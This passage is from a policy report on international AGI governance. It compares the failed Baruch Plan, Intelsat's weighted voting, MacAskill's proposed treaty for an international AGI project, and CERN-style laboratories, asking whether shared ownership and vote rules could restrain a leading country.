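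Other critics blame the American terms. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to go ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could have learned a great deal and then withdrawn. Meanwhile, the Americans kept making bombs, and had 13 by the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948.

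There is also good evidence that neither side negotiated sincerely. Historians think Baruch had little or no commitment to international control and preferred no deal to a compromise. By mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch also spent much of his effort on removing the veto, which Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann considered irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could already go to war with it, and if they were unwilling, changing the voting rules would not help much.

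Acheson's committee had suggested the same order of steps before Baruch did, starting with raw materials and leaving explosives until last. It had also left the United States free to go on making bombs for an unspecified time. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that the framers of this earlier plan were sincere, so even a sincere plan had much the same problem as Baruch's.

The best explanation for the plan's failure is a conflict of interests that neither draft removed. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. The United States relied on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe. Whichever side gave something up first would be vulnerable if the other then stopped cooperating.

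Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They think a clearer, better-informed process would probably not have saved the plan. Success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military power, or leaders who were far more worried about an arms race.

### What Zaidi and Dafoe take from the case

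Their study, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws nine lessons for powerful technologies:

1. In a crisis, governments may seriously consider proposals that would normally look naive.
2. People support or oppose international control for different reasons, and their views can change.
3. Support from people who put national power first is possible and may be crucial.
4. Secrecy and security will be central to the debate.
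5. Public opinion will probably have a powerful effect.
6. Technical experts can shape policy, though opponents may call them politically naive.
7. Governments muddle through more than they follow a grand strategy.
8. Agreement on a workable scheme is difficult.
9. Trying to cooperate carries risks of its own.

The lesson about secrecy matters most for accountability. In September 1944, two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. From November 1945, General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually estimated twenty years. His estimate relied partly on a secret effort to corner the world's uranium, so few people could challenge it. Truman believed him, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb less than four years later. The head of a secret AGI project could mislead a president about a rival's progress in the same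 way, even unintentionally.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single observation ("n=1") and that one large shock could have changed the result. They therefore advise readers to study how people made decisions and to put less weight on the outcome. The same caution applies to their own verdict, since nobody can test whether a better plan would also have failed in 1946.

They also list differences between atomic energy and AI:

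| | Atomic energy in the 1940s | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mainly private companies |
| Secrecy | Closely guarded | More open and international |
| Use | Few sites, unclear economic value | Widespread, with lower barriers to entry |
| Danger | Easy to understand | Subtler and more theoretical |
| Accidents | Easier to manage | Harder, because AI systems are complex and adaptive |
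| Verification | Easier to observe tests and control supplies | Harder |
| Military value | Levels off once a country can reliably retaliate | No obvious limit |

The politics also differed. The 1946 talks followed a catastrophic war and the destruction of two cities, but the powers involved had incompatible economic systems and little information about each other. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that great-power relations had become less zero-sum. Since then, AI companies have begun to withhold some of their strongest models, which has narrowed the contrast in secrecy between atomic energy and AI. The differences in verification and military value still make an AGI authority look harder to build than an atomic one.

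Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, adds that governments don't want even an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is much weaker than the authority Baruch proposed. The Global Digital Compact that UN members adopted in 2024 doesn't mention such an agency. Chesterman also notes that bodies like the UN often resist letting private companies participate directly, which is a serious problem when companies do most of the work on AI.

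### Three lessons for AI

Rufo Guerreschi founded the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in 2024. The coalition wants the United States and China to lead a treaty that would prevent superintelligence and grave misuse without concentrating power, and it hopes to win over President Trump through a few people who influence him. Guerreschi says the coalition can succeed where Baruch failed by using "a more effective treaty-making model".

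That depends on the claim that the original plan failed partly because of a bad process, and that a better one could have helped. There is little historical evidence for this. A smaller founding group, like the one later chosen for Intelsat, would have simplified the talks, but it would still have had to include the Soviet Union. The history does support Guerreschi's belief that a radical proposal can move quickly. The American plan went from a new committee to the United Nations in about five months. But Truman had lost interest by the middle of the same year, which shows the danger of relying on one leader's enthusiasm.

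The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. It calls giving up sovereignty in arms control "largely symbolic" and argues for making it less politically damaging. It suggests building trust first through shared technical standards and outside audits. Its model is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the superpowers checked each other's weapons with less need for inspectors on the ground.

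Gromyko objected to the Baruch Plan partly on grounds of sovereignty, but the plan also required real military concessions. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its atomic sites and abandon its bomb programme, and the United States would eventually have given up its main military advantage. The SALT agreements are a weak precedent for ceding authority to an international body, because both countries kept their arsenals and did their own checking. They better support the idea that rivals can agree on limits when each can verify them and neither has to disarm first. A similar agreement on AI would require a way to check what happens inside data centres that is as reliable as watching missiles from a distance.

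*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, an Oxford study (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager 2024), compares three kinds of international regime without choosing between them. Under the first, non-proliferation, countries would try to stop the technology from spreading and agree on norms for its use. Under the second, they would accept verified limits on its development and use. Under the third, an international monopoly would control the most dangerous work.

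Non-proliferation has the strongest precedent, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, though they warn that it may work less well for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. It would also do little to make the leading countries accountable, since they would keep their own AGI projects while trying to prevent projects elsewhere. Verified limits would address more risks, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The 1946 talks on the Baruch Plan, which failed to restrict nuclear weapons, are consistent with that finding.

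They argue that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, at a possible cost to national sovereignty. The consultants of 1946 made a similar argument for the Atomic Development Authority, and their reasoning was sound but incomplete. The Authority was never created, so it can't show that a monopoly would work. It would have needed access to every country's uranium, which Stalin was unlikely to allow. An AGI monopoly would need comparable access to advanced computers, and its members would have to decide who could dismiss the people running it, which neither the consultants nor Baruch had settled for the Authority.

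## Can shared ownership and weighted votes restrain the leading country?

Shared ownership and weighted votes can restrain a leading country while it still needs its partners. The best evidence is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that began in 1964. The United States accepted limits on its power there, and much tighter limits in 1973. But it expected its lead in satellites to shrink. A country that expected its lead in AGI to grow would have far less reason to accept such limits.

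### Why the United States shared its satellites

The United States could have built a satellite system alone, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. The Americans launched the first communications satellite in 1958. Congress set up a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), which raised $200 million from investors and ordered Intelsat's first satellite before any foreign partner had signed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they didn't have the technology.

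Even so, Congress committed the country to an international system in 1962, before American officials had consulted anyone abroad. The officials wanted a quick victory in the space race, and the United States led the Soviet Union in communications satellites. They also hoped that a system serving poor countries would spread American influence there and help keep them from becoming communist. An international system was also better propaganda than one the United States imposed on everyone else.

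The likely alternative was a monopoly run by AT&T, the American telephone company. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need more expensive ground stations. Most international telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The American military preferred satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, because troops could use them with simple, portable equipment.

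The Americans needed some foreign consent in any case. Other countries had to build ground stations or allow them on their territory, and an international body, in which each country had one vote, allocated the radio frequencies.

### How the 1964 votes worked

Under the interim agreements, each member's quota was the percentage of the costs it paid, the percentage of the satellites it owned and the number of votes it had on the governing committee. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States a quota of 61.0 percent, based on estimates of telephone traffic.

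MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share at 60.1 percent, which looks like a slip for 61.0. New members could take at most 17 percent in total, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room. A quota of 61.0 percent could therefore fall no lower than 50.6 percent (61.0 × 0.83), close to the minimum of 50.5 percent they report. A quota of 60.1 percent could have fallen to 49.9 percent, leaving the United States without a majority.

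| Members | Votes in 1964 | Votes if newcomers took all 17 percent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European members | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |

The committee tried to act unanimously, and usually did. If it couldn't, a simple majority settled ordinary matters, so the United States, with 61 votes in 1964, could win alone. Fourteen kinds of decision were harder to pass, including the type of satellite, the main budget categories, large contracts, launches and the price of using the system. These needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, or 73.5 in 1964. The other members together had only 39, so the United States had a veto.

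The United States also needed the support of at least one European member to pass a decision. With Canada, Australia and Japan on its side, it would have had 69.5 votes, four short of the total required. Britain had 8.4 votes, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each, so any one of those three would have been enough.

On some matters, the Europeans could only delay the United States. After sixty days, the required margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 votes for choosing the first global system's satellite and for the budgets, contracts and launches needed to complete its early stages. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so the United States could then win with their support alone. It had insisted on including them in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. The quorum used the same margin, so the Europeans couldn't prevent a meeting by staying away either.

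Europe's power to block decisions also depended on how many countries joined. If newcomers had taken their full 17 percent, they could have supplied the 12.5 extra votes by themselves. The rule ensured that the United States would always need partners, but didn't specify which ones.

Intelsat's members had good access to information but much less control over who ran the system. They could inspect the accounts, and COMSAT had to give their representatives whatever they needed to do their job. But COMSAT cast the American votes and also managed the satellites, and the agreement gave the committee no power to dismiss it.

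### How the United States gave up its majority

The founders agreed to negotiate permanent terms later, largely as a concession to the Europeans, who expected a stronger position once their technology improved. The committee had to report on the options by the start of 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference. The Americans also expected the Europeans' position to strengthen. They wanted control over the early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

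The interim terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), two-thirds of the member states had to accept the new terms, and those states together had to hold two-thirds of the quotas. The United States still had more than half the quotas, so nobody could force the change on it, but it agreed to give up power that it could legally have kept.

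The definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the country used the system, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. They also moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat in a transition that lasted until 1979. Regional satellite systems became easier to set up.

Those systems later competed with Intelsat, as did fibre-optic cables, and President Reagan allowed American competitors in 1984. Intelsat couldn't charge rich countries less than poor ones, so competing for rich customers meant lowering prices for everybody. The rich countries gradually stopped supporting the arrangement, and after the Cold War the United States had less need to win friends with satellites. The permanent organisation, which eighty-five nations formed in 1971 according to Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?*, became a private company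 thirty years later.

### The case for an Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat proves that several countries can build an important commercial and strategic technology together, and that both the leader and its allies can gain. Intelsat was also quick, taking two years to go from an American law to an international agreement and five more to cover the world. The Americans kept the first negotiations small and avoided the United Nations, where they feared Soviet delay and expected poorer countries to demand equal votes.

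The two authors don't claim that a joint AGI project is a good idea, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project. They also concede that AGI differs from satellites in several ways. AGI could be worth far more money and would matter more to armies. Governments have played a smaller part in AI than they did in satellites, so they would have to hire expertise quickly. The United States also depends more on its allies, above all for chip-making machines from ASML in the Netherlands and chips from TSMC in Taiwan. This gives the allies more bargaining power, though it could slow the talks.

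The military difference seems more serious than they suggest when they conclude that none of this undermines the model. Armed forces built their own classified satellites alongside Intelsat, so governments could share the commercial system without sharing the military one. Separating the two would be much harder with AGI, because a system that can do almost any mental work can also do military work.

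### Who could outvote whom in MacAskill's design?

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) gives a more detailed plan, with a draft treaty. He defines AGI more strictly than some writers do, since it must also be cheaper than human experts. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would ban the largest training runs outside the project.

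The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that don't conduct unauthorised training runs or attack members. The project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages. Companies could buy some of it but would get no votes, unlike the shareholders in Bostrom's investor-owned alternative.

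A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would include which company builds the AGI, what limits apply to its values, when to release it and how to amend the treaty. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

If all the equity counts, the United States is 14.7 percentage points short of the two-thirds needed for a major decision. The other eight founders have 15 points, so the nine could pass one by themselves only if almost all of those points were in favor. With enough votes from non-founding countries, the United States could lose the support of three of the other founders and still have the six founders it needs. Any four founders could block a major decision, and the United States could block one alone.

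The draft treaty weakens this protection, because it leaves out the requirement for two-thirds of the founders. If governments outside the founding group held the other 33 percent and could vote all of it, the United States would need less than half of their votes to pass a major decision against all eight of its founding partners.

The draft also doesn't say whether unsold equity counts towards the total, or equity that companies own. The 10 percent for countries in good standing is unclear too, since the treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and some of those countries would not be members. The answers make a large difference:

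| Equity that counts towards the total | American share of the vote | Two-thirds without partners? |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | No |
| All except the 23 percent for sale | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' 67 percent | 77.6% | Yes |

On the second reading, the American share would drop below two-thirds once other governments had bought slightly more than one percentage point of the equity. On the third, they would have to buy more than eleven percentage points. Either way, the United States would be strongest at the beginning, before any equity had been sold, when the project would be choosing a company and deciding what values to build in. Under the draft treaty, the United States could also make amendments alone. The simplest fix would be to calculate the two-thirds threshold from all the equity, sold or unsold, and restore the founders' rule to the treaty.

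MacAskill's list of major decisions also has gaps. It doesn't mention budgets, the appointment of the project's leaders or a decision to stop training, whereas Intelsat's members had a say over the main budget categories. The project would have to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes, and that policy might cover stopping training. If it didn't, the United States could apparently make all three decisions alone.

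MacAskill describes the plan as tentative and says many of its details are surely wrong. In the notes to the newsletter version of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has grown more hesitant about the whole idea. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have a fairly modest effect, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI do what people intend. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says the group doesn't plan to continue this line of work.

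### Equal votes at CERN

Under the founding Convention of CERN, the particle physics laboratory, each member state has one vote in the governing Council, although richer members contribute more money. Two-thirds of the members can appoint or dismiss the director-general, whereas Intelsat's members could not replace COMSAT. The Convention also rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

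Twelve European countries founded CERN, so each started with about 8 percent of the votes. Equal votes were acceptable partly because none of the twelve was far ahead of the rest, and the United States and the Soviet Union were not members. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, argue in *The European Commission is playing with words* that no European country could rival the superpowers alone. They credit CERN's success to its treaty, its stable public funding and its independence from industry and from any single country. Each CERN member sends one scientific and one political delegate.

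They want a "CERN for AI" on those terms, and complain that the European Commission has borrowed the name for supercomputing centres and research grants. Others use the name differently. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, says he wants countries to pool their AI development so that it is safe, secure and in the global interest. The European Frontier AI initiative is planning a non-profit laboratory, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*.

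The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has the most detailed European plan. Under its 2025 blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, member countries would keep ultimate control, and two independent expert boards would advise on the project's aims and on how it expands and releases its systems. The first members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Britain and Canada, with tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology. An earlier version, *CERN for AI*, put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years.

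This plan differs from CERN on openness. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* lists security among its four main requirements and suggests buying about 200,000 advanced Nvidia chips. A laboratory built to compete with the leading companies would have good reasons to keep its best work secret, and its members would then need another way to let outsiders check it.

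*A CERN for AI is a distraction* (2026) objects that the realistic version, a new European laboratory trying to catch up, would do little for safety. A version that paused the race and merged the leading companies might help, but the author considers it unrealistic. The author would prefer a treaty banning the most dangerous developments, followed by an inspectorate to enforce it. The first objection is persuasive if the aim is to restrain the leader, because a European laboratory would give its members votes over their own models but not over American ones. It could still make Europe less dependent on foreign companies, which is what many of its supporters want. One difficulty with the proposed treaty is that the countries with the leading companies would have to accept inspection.

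### What if the lead keeps growing?

At Intelsat, the United States gave up later influence that it expected to lose anyway, in return for control at the start. If its lead in AI grows, the main reason for such a trade would disappear, and MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to make it.

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* suggests that if AGI could quickly produce superintelligence, the project that built it might gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world, unless others soon restrained it. By then, a partner's threat to withhold money or chips might have little effect. The allies' bargaining power is greatest before the United States has enough chips to build AGI or can make them all at home.

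MacAskill's treaty is risky because, like Intelsat's first agreement, it is only an interim arrangement. The permanent terms could come as late as five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner. Waiting helped Intelsat's smaller members, but if the United States had a growing lead, delay would help it instead. Allies who expect such a lead should insist on permanent limits before they contribute, especially since the United States broke its wartime promises to Britain in 1946.

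MacAskill would back up the votes with physical controls. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If one country could use the switches alone, each founder would have the kind of veto that Baruch wanted to abolish for punishments. MacAskill admits that the United States might refuse. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. That would be easier to accept, but if another founder destroyed its chips, the American ones would keep running.

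The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and divide them among the founders. Six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock them. Shamir's secret sharing, one method MacAskill suggests, can split the decryption key in this way. Someone chooses a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and gives each founder a different point on its curve. Any six points are enough to calculate the key, but five give no information about it.

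This would work well against a government that seized a stored copy. It is weaker once the model is in use, because computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run it, and whoever controls those computers might copy the decrypted weights. The switches are also weaker if the host government can disconnect them. Both safeguards would need engineers from several countries at the American sites, with the right to inspect the equipment. They would also have to be agreed early, like the keys that Bostrom suggests.

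Inspection on that scale also makes secrets harder to keep, because spies could steal the work from any country that can check it. MacAskill lists the difficulty of keeping secrets among more participants as a drawback of an international project. He would limit this risk by starting with a few countries, most of which already share intelligence or supply the chip industry, and by giving other members less access. The project would also offer outsiders a share of the profits if they didn't build rival systems, so fewer of them might want to steal the work.

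Intelsat faced a milder version of the same problem. Its members could use inventions from the shared work without paying royalties, but the agreement excluded rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads. An AGI project could likewise let members see test results, safety records and computer logs without giving any of them a complete copy of the weights. They would learn less about the technology than Intelsat's members did, but they could probably still judge whether the leading country was keeping its promises.
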